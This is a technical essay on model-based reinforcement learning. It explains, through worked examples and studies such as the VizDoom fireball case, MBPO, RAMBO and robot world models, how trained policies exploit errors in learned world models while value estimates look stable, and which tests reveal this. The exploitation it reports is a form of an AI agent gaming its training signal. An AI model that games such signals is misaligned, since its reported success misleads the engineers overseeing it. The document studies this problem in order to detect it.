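The **Bellman error** is the difference between the two sides, and here it is zero everywhere. Repeated substitution, as in the formula for NEUBAY's long rollouts, moves the critic's own value further into the future. If the critic's values are bounded, the contribution of that value shrinks towards zero, leaving only the predicted return. The critic error is therefore also zero, and the whole difference between the estimate and the real return is model gap.

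This derivation doesn't use the true dynamics $T$. Even if two environments gave the same policy very different returns, training in the same learned model would produce the same critic and value curve for both. Convergence doesn't depend on $T$ either. For a fixed policy, each exact update over all states and actions shrinks the critic's largest error, measured against the policy's value in the model, to at most $\gamma$ times its former size, whatever transition probabilities the model uses.

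*Rollback* (2026) reports that, in a curling task, the learned model moved a stone to the edge of the target after it had stopped at the centre. According to the paper, this error changes the imagined shot's score and therefore the value labels used to train the policy. A critic that fitted those labels exactly would be wrong about the real shot.

In actual training, short rollouts and mixed-in real data both move the critic's estimates away from the predicted return. The argument therefore shows that a policy can exploit its model while value estimates stay stable, but not how often this happens.

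### A safe action and a risky one

An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 chooses between two actions. The safe action gives a reward of 0.6 now and at every later step, so its value is 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6. The risky action gives no reward now. With probability $p$ it leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, and otherwise to a state that never gives any reward. Its value is 0.9 × $p$ × 10 = $9p$.

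The true value of $p$ is 0.2, so the risky action is worth 1.8. The model is correct except that it sets $p$ to 0.7, which makes the risky action look worth 6.3. The model therefore ranks the two actions in the wrong order (a value inversion), and a policy trained in it takes the risky one. The policy earns 1.8 instead of the 6 it would get from the safe action, a loss of 70%. The critic settles at 6.3, with no critic error and a model gap of 4.5. That estimate is well below the maximum of 10 that the rewards allow, and only 5% above the safe action's true value.

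The curve on the way there is smooth too. Start every estimate at zero and update each state and action once per sweep. After $n$ sweeps, the two estimates are

$$\hat Q_n(\text{safe}) = 6\,(1-0.9^{n}), \qquad \hat Q_n(\text{risky}) = 6.3\,(1-0.9^{n-1})$$

The safe action has the higher estimated value for the first 11 sweeps. On the 12th, the risky action overtakes it, at about 4.32 against 4.31, and the policy switches. The policy's real return drops from 6 to 1.8. The higher of the two estimates, which an engineer would plot, rises by 0.21 in both the sweep before the switch and the sweep that causes it, and by 0.20 in the next.

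A model could learn a success rate of 0.7 even if it fits its training data correctly. *VLAW* (2026), a paper on robot world models, describes over-optimism as a known problem that arises because successful demonstrations dominate the training data. Suppose people tried the risky action 100 times and succeeded 20 times, then kept all the successes but only nine of the failures. The success rate in the dataset would be 20 out of 29, or 0.69, which is enough to make the risky action look better. A held-out portion of the same dataset would have about the same success rate, so it wouldn't reveal the error.

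It is also plausible for one transition to contain the whole error. *Events, Not Pixels* (2026) studied released world models for 26 Atari games and replaced selected imagined transitions with the real ones. In a probe of Seaquest, replacing three transitions around a reward removed almost all of the error in the return, while replacing three random ones removed little. The transitions that mattered did not look wrong on the screen.

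### How wrong must the model be before it shows?

The table varies the model's belief about $p$ while the true value stays at 0.2.

| Model's belief about $p$ | Action chosen | Critic's final estimate | Real return | Estimate above the safe value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | safe | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0% |
| 0.7 | risky | 6.3 | 1.8 | 5% |
| 0.8 | risky | 7.2 | 1.8 | 20% |
| 0.9 | risky | 8.1 | 1.8 | 35% |
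| 1.0 | risky | 9.0 | 1.8 | 50% |

The policy switches from the safe action when the model's predicted probability of success passes two thirds. It then takes the full loss, though the value estimate has hardly moved. As the model's error grows further, the estimate becomes more inflated, but the policy's loss stays the same. An engineer who knew that the safe action earns 6, and who investigated any estimate more than 20% above that, would miss the exploitation at every predicted probability between 0.67 and 0.8. Even if the model predicted success with probability 1, the estimate would stay under the ceiling.

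Varying the true $p$ instead does not change the value estimate. With the model's $p$ fixed at 0.7, the value curve is the same whether the true $p$ is 0.65, which gives a real return of 5.85 and a trivial loss, or 0, which gives a return of 0.

### The monsters that never fired

The best-known experimental case has no critic. Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent for a scenario in the video game VizDoom in which monsters throw fireballs from across a room. The agent scores one point for each time step it survives, up to 2,100, and solves the task if it averages above 750. Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 episodes of random play and used them to train a network to predict the next compressed frame and whether the agent would die. They then evolved a small controller entirely inside this model.

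In early experiments, the agent found a way to move that kept the model's monsters from firing a single fireball during some rollouts. When a fireball started to form, the agent could extinguish it by moving in a certain way. The controller received the model's hidden state as input, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to access to the game engine's internal memory.

Their main remedy was a temperature setting that makes the model's predictions more random and so harder to exploit. They trained an agent at each of several temperatures and tested it in the real game.

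| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |

The agents from the two lowest temperatures had nearly perfect scores in the model but had learned nothing useful. In the real game, they did no better than a random policy, which scored 210. Anyone who chose the temperature by the score in the model would have picked the worst of the five agents.

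The agent that extinguished fireballs is probably a clearer example of exploitation than the rows with the largest gaps, because its score depended on behaviour that worked only in the model. At a temperature of 0.1, the monsters failed to fire whatever the agent did, so almost any policy would have scored well there, and the agent did not have to find an error or learn to dodge.

The scores stayed bounded because episodes had a time limit. The evolutionary method used only total scores, so the experiment shows that predicted return can stay bounded while the policy fails in the real environment, but it doesn't show how a critic would have behaved. With a discount factor of 0.99, an accurate critic's estimate would have been 100 points for surviving forever and about 86 for surviving 193 steps. Discounting would therefore have reduced a nearly elevenfold difference in survival time to a difference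 of about 14 points.

### Predictions that rise while the policy gets worse

In Kurutach and colleagues' swimming-robot experiment, predicted performance rose as real performance fell. In each round, they collected 3,000 new steps of real data, refitted their single model, and trained the policy until its predicted performance levelled off. By then, the policy was worse than at the start of the round. The reward function was given, not learned, so the errors were all in the predicted movement. Using ensembles of 5, 10 and then 20 models steadily improved real performance, most clearly on harder robots, where a policy has more opportunity to exploit a single model.

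Later studies found similar results with a more realistic robot. Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Offline Robotic World Model*, trained walking policies for the four-legged ANYmal D from recorded data, subtracting a penalty from the reward where an ensemble of five networks disagreed. When the penalty's coefficient was 0.5 or less, the policies earned high rewards in the model, but outside it the robot often collided with things or failed to walk. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) reproduces this pattern. Without a penalty, the policy earned more in the model and visited more uncertain states. As the penalty grew, the gap between the policy's returns in the model and in the reference simulator narrowed.

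Both ANYmal studies report rewards, not critic estimates. In both, the exploiting policies had the higher predicted rewards, so the inflation was visible. But successful training also raises predicted rewards, and only a test outside the model can distinguish it from exploitation.

#### A collapse with no trace in the model

In one recent case, even the predicted reward gave no useful signal. *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (Kieto, 2026) trained a policy for a battle game between two teams of five heroes entirely in a learned model, using imagined episodes of 1,400 steps. After every update, the policy played 60 real games on each side against a fixed opponent. In two runs, with learning rates that differed sixfold, the policy rose to about 30 wins in 60 games on its stronger side, then fell to between zero and eight within four to six updates. Restarting from an earlier policy led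 to the same collapse.

For one of these runs, Kieto correlated real wins with several measurements from inside the model. The correlation was 0.23 for imagined reward, 0.29 for imagined experience points, 0.16 for imagined deaths, −0.10 for towers and −0.37 for the randomness of the policy. Real wins correlated much more strongly with kills (0.84) and deaths (0.82) in the real game. Wins, kills and deaths fell together because the policy was learning not to fight. The training reward penalised deaths, and the model gave too much reward for gaining experience in safety, so avoiding combat scored well in imagination.

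Kieto does not list critic estimates. A critic that had accurately learned the model's returns should have roughly followed the imagined reward, so it probably would have given no warning either. This is an inference from one run, but the run is the closest case in these studies to the worked example.

Kieto also tested whether the model was the cause. The original model predicted the right number of tower falls on its training games, but on the final policy's own games it predicted 1.79 times the actual number. Retraining on the policy's recent games reduced this ratio to 1.16. Kieto then froze each model and trained the same starting policy in both, with two random seeds per model. The policy won 53% of its real games before this training, 49% after training in the original model, and 58% after training in the retrained one. Since only the model differed, model errors account for the nine-point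 difference, though other parts of the method contributed to the final policy's 70% win rate.

### Robots that succeed on video

Many recent robot studies train policies inside models that generate video. In *WoVR*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used such a model with a classifier that judges from each generated frame whether the robot has succeeded. They show the model generating a successful grasp that fails when the real robot attempts it. During training, the success rate in the model could keep climbing while the rate in the true environment lagged behind. After they retrained the model on the improved policy's own attempts, the two rates moved closer together.

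The lag was milder than a collapse, since average success on two groups of tasks still rose from 50.0% to 75.8% with a model trained only on the original policy's attempts. Adding another 1,000 attempts by the original policy to the model's training data raised success only to 77.5%, while adding 1,000 by the improved policy raised it to 82.5%. The model errors that mattered were evidently in states the original policy seldom reached. The method scores imagined attempts against one another instead of using a critic, and a success rate cannot exceed 100% however wrong the model is.

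*GroundedDream* (2026) ran several versions of a robot policy in two existing world models. Both models overestimated success, especially for the weaker versions, which compressed the differences between good and bad policies. The model in the worked example similarly compresses the difference between two options worth 6 and 1.8 by valuing them at 6 and 6.3. Errors of this kind need not push any estimate above what a good policy would earn.

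#### The same model, a different policy

A model can also work well for one policy and poorly for another. In *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained DreamerV3 agents on 31 tasks. One agent collected its own data, and a second trained offline on the same batches in the same order but started from different random weights. In a simple maze, only the first agent reached the goal, and offline agents also tended to do worse on other tasks.

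Chen and colleagues attribute this to exploitation. The first agent collects data that correct its own model's mistakes, whereas the second has data suited to another agent's model. But in a follow-up, the second agent still did worse, to varying degrees, when they gave it the first agent's world model throughout training. This result is compatible with exploitation because the model gap depends on the policy, but faults in the second agent's policy or critic could also have contributed.

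### What RENEW demonstrates

*RENEW*, from July 2026, aims to repair model exploitation, but its experiments do not show a policy exploiting a model. In the main repair experiment, the researchers trained small ensembles on recorded transitions from grid mazes, using 500 transitions per network. They then improved the models with 1,600 preference labels, each marking which of two predicted transitions was more realistic. A program that knew the true maze supplied the labels in place of a person.

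In 10-by-10 mazes, the share of transitions that the model predicted correctly rose from 87.6% to 97.2% when the labels were concentrated on uncertain transitions, and to 93.2% when they were spread evenly. The targeted labels also did better at the three other maze sizes. The researchers trained no policy in the models and reported no returns or value estimates. They showed that the models had fewer errors for a policy to exploit, which is useful but weaker than showing that a policy exploited the models less.

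A model with 97.2% accuracy can still wrongly predict that an agent can pass through a wall. The paper illustrates exploitation with a path that reaches the goal in three steps by passing through a wall, when the valid route takes seven. Suppose reaching the goal pays 1 and the discount factor is 0.9. Under the model, an accurate critic would value the shortcut at 0.81 and the seven-step route at 0.53. In the real maze, a policy that kept walking into the wall would earn nothing. But 0.81 is also the correct value for any agent that really is three steps from the goal, so the estimate looks normal.

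### Does a harmful gap usually show as inflation?

A defender of value curves could reply that the worked example is contrived, and that a policy which does badly because of model error will usually have a noticeably high estimate. In one sense it always will, since 6.3 is plainly too high for a policy that earns 1.8. But seeing this requires the real return. Without it, an engineer can at best compare the estimate with the return of some known policy $\pi_0$, such as the one that collected the data. For a trained policy $\hat\pi$ and an accurate critic,

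$$\underbrace{\hat\eta(\hat\pi) - \eta(\pi_0)}_{\text{visible excess}} \;=\; \underbrace{\hat\eta(\hat\pi) - \eta(\hat\pi)}_{\text{model gap}} \;-\; \underbrace{\eta(\pi_0) - \eta(\hat\pi)}_{\text{real loss}}$$

With the safe action as $\pi_0$, this is 0.3 = 4.5 − 4.2. The real loss of 4.2 cancels most of the 4.5 gap, so only 0.3 of it is visible.

If the model estimates the value of $\pi_0$ correctly, successful training in the model guarantees only that the excess isn't negative. If the model underestimates that value, the excess can be negative. Suppose the model values the safe action at 5 instead of 6 and puts $p$ at 0.6. The risky action is then worth 5.4 in the model, so the policy takes it and loses the same 70%, while the critic settles at 5.4, below the 6 that the safe action would really have earned.

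The reply is stronger when the engineer knows roughly what the best policy can earn. In VizDoom, the best score on the public leaderboard was 820, so a score of 2,086 in the model should have looked suspicious. But in offline reinforcement learning, the usual aim is to beat the policy that collected the data, and nobody knows how much improvement is possible. If that policy earned 3 and the engineer hoped for 6, an estimate of 6.3 would look like success.

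It is also stronger when training can search through many errors. Suppose there are a hundred risky actions, all with a true $p$ of 0.2, and the dataset contains three attempts at each. There is a 55% chance that at least one action succeeded in all three attempts. A model that used the observed frequencies as its probabilities would put that action's $p$ at 1 and its value at 9, which is 1.5 times the value of the safe action. The optimizer's curse makes the policy worse here, but the inflated value estimate also makes the problem easier to see.

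Whether value estimates stay stable depends a lot on the kind of mistake the model makes. If it predicts reward that isn't there, the excess can build up at every step, as with the walker's stride that raised the estimate from 250 to 450. If it misses a failure, the predicted return is the return for success. A model that misses the walker's fall predicts about 400, which is what a good walker gets. Missed failures seem common in the cases above: the imagined grasp that holds, the monsters that don't fire, and, in Kieto's retrained model, heroes that die less than half as often as they should.

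## Which methods keep value estimates stable without correcting the model?

The critic's design can also keep value estimates stable. *WOMBET* (2026), which uses a world model to transfer experience to a new environment, normalises the signals inside its critics and takes the lowest of several estimates. The paper describes the result as "bounded and stable value estimates", though neither technique changes the world model's predictions.

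Stable value estimates don't help distinguish a good model from a bad one if the critic would produce them with either. How far this applies depends on the method, since some methods only restrict the critic's estimates, while others also change which policy training tends to produce.

### Limits on the critic's numbers

**Layer normalisation** acts on the critic's hidden layers. The critic's output is a weighted sum of the $k$ numbers in its last hidden layer. Layer normalisation subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation, so their squares always add up to $k$. The network then sets negative numbers to zero, which can only shorten the vector. If $h$ is the normalised vector and $w$ holds the output weights, then

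$$|\hat Q(s,a)| = |w^\top \mathrm{relu}(h)| \;\le\; \|w\|\,\|h\| \;=\; \sqrt{k}\,\|w\|$$

Ball, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data*, give this argument but write the bound as $\|w\|$, without the factor $\sqrt{k}$ that standard layer normalisation produces. For a layer of 256 units, the factor is 16. (The formula omits the adjustable scale and offset that layer normalisation often includes.)

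The bound holds at every state and action, however far from the data. Ball and colleagues illustrate this with a small network trained, with and without normalisation, on points within a circle. Outside the circle, the output kept growing with distance without normalisation but levelled off with it. Such growth lets an untrained value move further than the trained one, which can multiply the error.

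But the bound depends on the weights, which training can enlarge. A critic with 256 units needs a weight norm of at least 25 to output the steady walker's 400. With a norm of 50, it could output up to 800 for other inputs. If a faulty model predicts a return of 600, a normalised critic can learn that value too.

**Categorical critics** have a firmer limit. They divide a fixed range of returns into bins with centres $z_1 < \dots < z_m$, and the network outputs a probability $p_i$ for each bin. The estimate is the average of the centres:

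$$\hat Q(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} p_i(s,a)\, z_i, \qquad z_1 \le \hat Q(s,a) \le z_m$$

Training becomes a classification problem, so each target must be turned into a set of probabilities. DreamerV3 and the related system TD-MPC2 use the two-hot method, which splits the probability between the two bins nearest the target. With bins 10 points apart, a target of 367 puts 0.3 on 360 and 0.7 on 370. HL-Gauss spreads the probability over more bins, in a bell curve around the target. Voelcker and colleagues use HL-Gauss in MAD-TD, so that critic's estimates could not leave their fixed range.

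No change to the weights can push the estimate out of the range, so a critic that would otherwise explode may settle near the top instead. Suppose the range ends at 1,000 and the estimate for a state the critic wasn't trained on has drifted up to 1,000. For a walker that earns 4 points a step, the target one step earlier is 4 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 994, and the estimate can stay there indefinitely. The curve would look as if it had converged, but at about two and a half times the right value.

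A range can also be too wide to exclude much. Designers sometimes space the bins logarithmically so that one critic suits many tasks. Bins from −10 to 10 on that scale cover values from $-(e^{10}-1)$ to $e^{10}-1$, or about −22,000 to 22,000.

**Target clipping** replaces any target outside a chosen range with the nearest limit of that range. If the upper limit is the largest reward divided by $1-\gamma$, clipping from above removes only values that no policy could earn. A tighter limit can also hide an inflated return that the critic has correctly learned from a bad model.

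### Deliberate pessimism

Many algorithms train two critics and use the lower estimate in the target. For two estimates,

$$\min(Q_1, Q_2) = \frac{Q_1+Q_2}{2} - \frac{|Q_1-Q_2|}{2}$$

Taking the minimum of two critics' estimates sets the target to their average minus half their difference. This helps when the critics' estimates differ for an unfamiliar action, and RAVL applies it to the ends of rollouts. But when both critics have learned the same error from the same synthetic transitions, their estimates agree and nothing is subtracted. Voelcker and colleagues similarly note that the minimum is sure to underestimate on average if the critics' errors are independent noise, but that this assumption may not hold in complex settings.

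The subtraction also builds up through bootstrapping. If it lowers the value at every next state by $d$, the estimate ends up lower by

$$\frac{\gamma d}{1-\gamma}$$

which is $99\,d$ at a discount factor of 0.99. Two critics that differ by only 4 points everywhere would lower the walker's estimate by 198 points. Ball and colleagues warn that the minimum can be too conservative, especially on tasks with rare rewards, and recommend testing it separately for each environment.

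An **uncertainty penalty** changes the reward instead. MOPO and its relatives train on $\hat r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a)$, where $u$ measures how uncertain the model is. The policy then maximises

$$\hat\eta_\lambda(\pi) = \hat\eta(\pi) - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t u(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

where the expectation is over what happens in the model. The second term depends on where the policy goes, so the penalty can change which policy is best. It can steer the policy away from doubtful parts of the model, even though the model's predictions there stay as wrong as before.

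Taking the minimum over critics can also steer the policy, but it does so away from places where the critics disagree. These may not be the places where the model is wrong, especially after the critics have trained on the model's output for a long time.

#### The same faulty model under each device

In the earlier choice between a safe and a risky action, the safe action is worth 6 and the risky one is worth 1.8. Suppose the model predicts that the risky action always succeeds, which makes its estimated value 9.

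| Device | Estimate for the risky action | Action chosen | Real return |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.0 | risky | 1.8 |
| Layer normalisation, or bins that reach 20 | 9.0 | risky | 1.8 |
| Lower of two critics that agree | 9.0 | risky | 1.8 |
| Targets clipped at 7 | 6.3 | risky | 1.8 |
| Penalty of 3.5 on the risky action | 5.5 | safe | 6.0 |

(The layer-normalised critic needs weights large enough to output 9.)

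Clipping gives the most misleading value curve. It lowers the value of the rewarding state from 10 to 7, so the critic values the risky action one step earlier at 0.9 × 7 = 6.3. An unclipped critic would give the same estimate if the model put the chance of success at 0.7. The model is much less accurate than that, but the curve no longer shows the error, and the policy still picks the wrong action.

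Only the penalty prevents the loss, and only if the model's uncertainty is high at the risky action. If the networks in the ensemble all trained on the same records, with most of the failures left out, they could all predict that the action succeeds, and the penalty would be close to zero.

### When the two errors cancel

A pessimistic critic can make a faulty model look accurate. Take the walker whose real return is 250 but whose stride the model overrates by 2 points a step. The predicted return is 450, so the model gap is 200. If the walker also has the two critics that differ by 4 points everywhere, the estimate settles at 252:

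$$\underbrace{252 - 250}_{\text{total error}} \;=\; \underbrace{(252 - 450)}_{\text{critic error}} \;+\; \underbrace{(450 - 250)}_{\text{model gap}}$$

Testing this policy in the real environment would show that the critic's estimate was accurate to within 2 points. The estimate would be "stable" in even the strictest of the four senses.

Training could still choose the wrong policy. Suppose the model also correctly predicts a return of 300 for an ordinary stride. The same pessimism lowers that estimate to 102, so training selects the overrated stride, estimated at 252, and loses 50 points of real return. Applying equal pessimism to every policy lowers all the estimates but doesn't change their ranking. To prevent this error, the pessimism has to be larger where the model overrates the outcome.

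How often this happens is unclear, because comparing the critic with the real return gives only the sum of the two errors. For example, CBOP's estimates were too low on average, so its pessimism must have outweighed any positive model gap, but the comparison doesn't show how large that gap was.

### A calm critic trained on a broken model

In the DeepMind Control Suite, MBPO's value estimates fell to around $-10^8$ or stayed near zero. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil added layer normalisation to the critic without changing the model. This reduced the most extreme estimates, but the critic frequently settled near zero, and MBPO still could not consistently beat SAC.

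Every return on these tasks lies between 0 and 100, so an estimate near zero does not look wrong. On the task where a humanoid has to stand up, it was also roughly what the critic should have learned from its data, because about 95% of each training batch came from the model, which predicted rewards near zero. The estimate could even be close to the real return, since a policy that never learns to stand earns very little. The model's predictions were badly wrong for good policies, but training never produced a good policy that would have revealed the error.

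Barkley and Fridovich-Keil measured the model's prediction error on its own training data, as a percentage of the size of the correct answer. On six tasks from OpenAI Gym, the benchmark on which MBPO became known for performing well, the error settled well below 25%. It stayed above 25% on the tasks where MBPO failed, and exceeded 100% on the two with a hopping robot. They also tried 174 combinations of settings in 441 runs on two of the tasks. Some reduced the model error, but none gave consistently good performance.

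#### Two faults in the model's training targets

In an October 2025 follow-up, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil traced most of the trouble to what the model was learning to predict. One fault was that states and rewards differed in scale, which had kept the humanoid's model from learning the reward. If a state variable has a typical size of 10 and the reward a typical size of 1, a 10% error in the state variable adds as much to the squared error as a 100% error in the reward.

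The other fault was that MBPO's model predicts the change in state rather than the next state. This is standard practice and often sensible, since most state variables change slowly. On the humanoid, however, it greatly increased the networks' predicted variance, which made the synthetic transitions unreliable. Predicting the next state directly reduced the variance.

On the seven tasks where MBPO had failed, rescaling the targets alone gave modest gains, and direct prediction alone left returns close to random. MBPO beat SAC on five of these tasks, but only with both changes. The other two tasks use a hopping robot whose touch sensor readings jump abruptly when it contacts the ground, and the model's smooth predictions fit these jumps poorly. Without the sensor reading, MBPO with both changes matched SAC at standing but not at hopping.

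#### Uncertainty devices did not help either

Barkley and Fridovich-Keil also tested two methods derived from MBPO that use the ensemble's disagreement as a safeguard. M2AC keeps the half of the synthetic transitions on which the networks disagree least and subtracts a penalty from their rewards. MACURA rejects every transition whose disagreement exceeds a threshold. On the standing humanoid, both performed about as well as a random policy, and both improved once the researchers repaired the model.

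The penalty failed because it can only lower a reward, and these rewards were already too low. Networks trained on the same badly scaled target may also make the same wrong predictions. The experiment covers one task, with one-step rollouts and no thorough retuning of either method, so it doesn't show that uncertainty-based methods fail in general.

The model's mistakes made good behaviour look worthless, which is not exploitation. But the value estimates were stable even though the model was too poor to train on, so stable estimates can't be a general sign that a model is sound.

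### When the safeguard distorts the values

RAMBO, an offline method, guards against exploitation by making the model itself pessimistic. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *RAMBO-RL*, set up a game in which the policy tries to raise its value in the model and the model tries to lower it. The model's training minimises

$$\lambda\,V^{\pi}_{\widehat T} \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,r,s')\sim\mathcal D}\big[\log \widehat T(s', r \mid s,a)\big]$$

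where $V^\pi_{\widehat T}$ is the policy's value in the model and $\mathcal D$ is the dataset. The second term keeps the model close to the recorded transitions. Away from them nothing opposes the first term, so the model learns to predict bad outcomes there. This requires no estimate of uncertainty, but it doesn't make the model more accurate.

In a small example, the data covered actions between −0.3 and 0.3, and larger actions in that range led to better states. Plain MBPO extended the trend beyond that range, overestimated the value of an action near 1, and chose it. With the adversarial term, the policy chose an action near 0.3, the best one in the data, as intended.

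On the standard benchmarks, Rigter and colleagues set $\lambda$, the weight on the adversarial term, to 0.0003, or to zero where that worked better. They warned that too large a weight could make training unstable and the Q-values extremely negative. In *Model-Based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning*, Qiao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested different weights on nine D4RL datasets. Weights of 0, 0.0003 and 0.005 gave almost the same value estimates and scores. At 0.05 and 0.1, the estimates diverged to very negative values and performance collapsed. The gradients of the adversarial term exploded on two of the nine datasets at 0.05 and on seven at 0.1.

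The weight of 0.05 is about 170 times the published one, although Qiao and colleagues describe the tuning as only slight. Their experiment shows that it is hard to control the value estimates by adjusting the weight, because they barely change until training breaks down. It doesn't show that RAMBO severely underestimates values at its usual setting.

It is also uncertain whether the critic was at fault. RAMBO's model predicts rewards as well as states, so the adversarial term can push the predicted rewards far below any in the data. An extremely negative value estimate might then be close to the return in that model, and the distortion would be a large negative model gap.

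Qiao and colleagues propose a replacement, ROMI, which trains the model to predict next states whose value is close to the lowest value found within a distance $\xi$ of the recorded next state. They varied $\xi$ from 0.01 to 10 on a HalfCheetah dataset and a walker dataset, and saw neither a collapse nor severe underestimation. On the HalfCheetah data, a larger $\xi$ gave clearly lower estimates. ROMI's scores on twelve locomotion datasets totaled 953.5, against 804.1 for RAMBO, with $\xi$ tuned for performance on each dataset.

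Controllable pessimism is useful, but it makes the height of ROMI's value curve depend on $\xi$, which the designer chooses. A low curve may therefore reflect a large $\xi$ rather than an accurate model.

#### Choosing settings by the value curve

Rigter and colleagues also used value estimates to choose between three RAMBO configurations without testing them in the real environment. They took the average Q-value at the end of training, added its variance over the last 100 iterations, and picked the configuration with the lowest sum. On six of the twelve locomotion datasets, the rule picked the configuration that performed best in real tests. It worked fairly well overall, with a total score of 785.5, compared with 826.2 when real tests guided the choice.

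It worked best when the value estimates exploded. The table shows the sum and then the real score for two datasets of the mixed type.

| Robot | 2-step rollouts, $\lambda$ = 0.0003 | 5-step rollouts, $\lambda$ = 0.0003 | 5-step rollouts, $\lambda$ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 23 million; 6.7 | 4.3 million; 62.1 | 259.0; 85.0 |
| Hopper | 262.4; 96.6 | 309.1; 93.5 | 263.4; 36.7 |

On the walker, the rule avoided two configurations with very large sums and selected the best policy. On Hopper, all three sums were modest. The rule selected the best configuration by a margin of one point, but ranked the failed one above another that scored 93.5.

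The Hopper result may be a case of exploitation with stable values. The two configurations with five-step rollouts differ only in the adversarial term, which guards against exploitation. Removing it cut the score from 93.5 to 36.7 without inflating the sum. However, Rigter and colleagues did not report the policy's predicted return, which would show whether the policy exploited the model. The drop may also be unreliable, because Qiao and colleagues found almost no difference between weights of 0 and 0.0003 in their own runs.

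### Why use these devices at all?

These methods prevent a real failure, and without them training may not produce a useful policy to examine. Ball and colleagues trained SAC online with half of each batch drawn from previously recorded data. On complex tasks the Q-values diverged, and layer normalisation in the critic stopped the divergence and improved performance.

*Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL* reports that SAC's scores on Hopper and the walker stayed near zero without the slowly updated copy of the critic that it uses for its targets. With layer normalisation added, SAC without the copy did as well as standard SAC.

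Ball and colleagues also chose layer normalisation because it does not keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour. This helps in online training, because the policy can explore unfamiliar actions and the real outcomes can correct the critic. Leaving the policy this free is riskier inside a fixed model, where an unfamiliar action may lead to a prediction error that no new data will correct.

Voelcker and colleagues argue that early in training, when data are scarce, a slightly wrong value estimate that converges can be more useful than one that diverges. They use this argument to defend synthetic data, but it applies equally to a critic with limits on its output. They also caution that architectural changes can prevent catastrophic overestimation without ensuring that the critic generalises correctly.

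Stabilising the critic can also help researchers find other problems. When MBPO's policies kept failing after layer normalisation had reduced the extreme estimates, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil took this as a sign that the critic was not the only source of error, so they examined the model's predicted rewards.

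## Which tests show whether a policy is exploiting its model?

The most direct test is to run the trained policy in both the learned model and the real environment and compare its returns. The difference is the policy's model gap, and *RENEW* defines exploitation in terms of this gap. When real trials are too costly or dangerous, engineers have to rely on recorded data, which give weaker evidence.

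### Running the same policy in both

In 2019, Janner and colleagues made an early comparison of this kind using a Hopper policy trained with MBPO. MBPO's best schedule for Hopper lengthened the training rollouts from 1 step to 15. They recorded a 450-step hopping sequence in the real environment and replayed its actions 1,000 times in the model. The predicted positions spread out over time until the regular hopping motion was hard to recognise, but the policy's cumulative returns in the model and in the environment were highly correlated. They concluded that a policy may not exploit its model at all if the training rollouts are short enough.

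A high correlation between model and real returns is limited evidence against exploitation, because cumulative return rises steadily in both settings. If the robot earned 3 points a step in reality and 6 in the model, the two curves would be perfectly correlated even though the model predicted twice the real return. MBPO's models tended to underestimate real returns across the test tasks, so the model gap was usually negative, which is more informative than the correlation.

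A negative gap between predicted and real return doesn't rule out exploitation. Suppose the model underestimates the return by 100 points for the policy before training and by 20 points for the policy after training. The predicted improvement is then 80 points larger than the real one. Detecting this requires running both policies in both the model and the environment.

Spieler and Behnke (2026), in *Dream-MPC*, made a similar comparison of predicted and actual returns for a planner. Before each step, their method generates five candidate action sequences with a policy, adjusts each one to raise its predicted return, and carries out the first action of the best. On Acrobot Swingup, a task in which a single motor must swing a two-part pendulum upright, the predicted and actual returns differed little on average over three training seeds with ten test episodes each. Spieler and Behnke took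 this as a sign that the policy may not be exploiting the model.

They suggest that the short prediction horizon and replanning at every step help, and warn that models of other tasks may be less accurate. The method also optimised only lightly against the model, making one adjustment per candidate. In other experiments, more adjustments or a longer horizon sometimes lowered performance, and they suggest an inaccurate model may be the cause. A gap that is small under light optimisation could therefore grow under heavier optimisation.

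### What makes the comparison fair

The two returns have to use the same discount factor and horizon. The steady walker's discounted return of 400, for example, drops to about 254 if the horizon is 100 steps. The starting states also have to match. MBPO's training rollouts start from recorded states, many of them in mid-stride, whereas a real episode starts with the robot standing still.

Episode ends are easy to get wrong. Suppose the model correctly predicts that a walker falls after 47 steps, but the code that runs the model doesn't stop there. If the reward predictor keeps giving 1 point a step, the predicted return comes out about 62 points too high, which would look like a model gap. Uncertainty penalties and bonuses for random actions can cause similar false gaps if only one of the two returns includes them.

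The policy must also choose its actions from the states the model predicts. Wissmann, Hein and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Why long model-based rollouts are no reason for bad Q-value estimates*, using a simulated cart that balances a pole. When they replayed a fixed sequence of actions, none of their models stayed close to the true path for hundreds of steps. When the policy reacted to the predicted states, even a model trained for only ten epochs deviated only slightly, because a balancing policy corrects small deviations in the model just as it would in reality. Replaying MBPO's hopping sequence therefore probably exaggerated how far the model would drift under the policy itself.

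A policy's reactions to the model can also widen the gap. The VizDoom agent extinguished fireballs by responding to them as they formed, so replaying actions recorded in the real game might not have revealed the problem.

Finally, the comparison needs enough real episodes. Model rollouts are easy to generate in large numbers, so most of the statistical uncertainty comes from the real episodes. If episode returns have a standard deviation of 50, the average of ten episodes has a standard error of about 16, and a gap of less than about 30 points between predicted and real returns could easily be chance. Averaging over training seeds can also hide a single policy that exploits its model among several that don't.

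An engineer can also use long model rollouts to measure the critic's error without any new real data, by comparing the rollouts' return with the critic's estimate.

### Why one accurate prediction is not enough

Suppose the model predicts a return of 300 for the trained policy, and the policy earns 300 in the real environment, so the model gap is zero. Another policy might earn 350 in the real environment even though the model predicts only 250 for it. Training in the model would reject this better policy, and testing only the chosen policy can't reveal the mistake.

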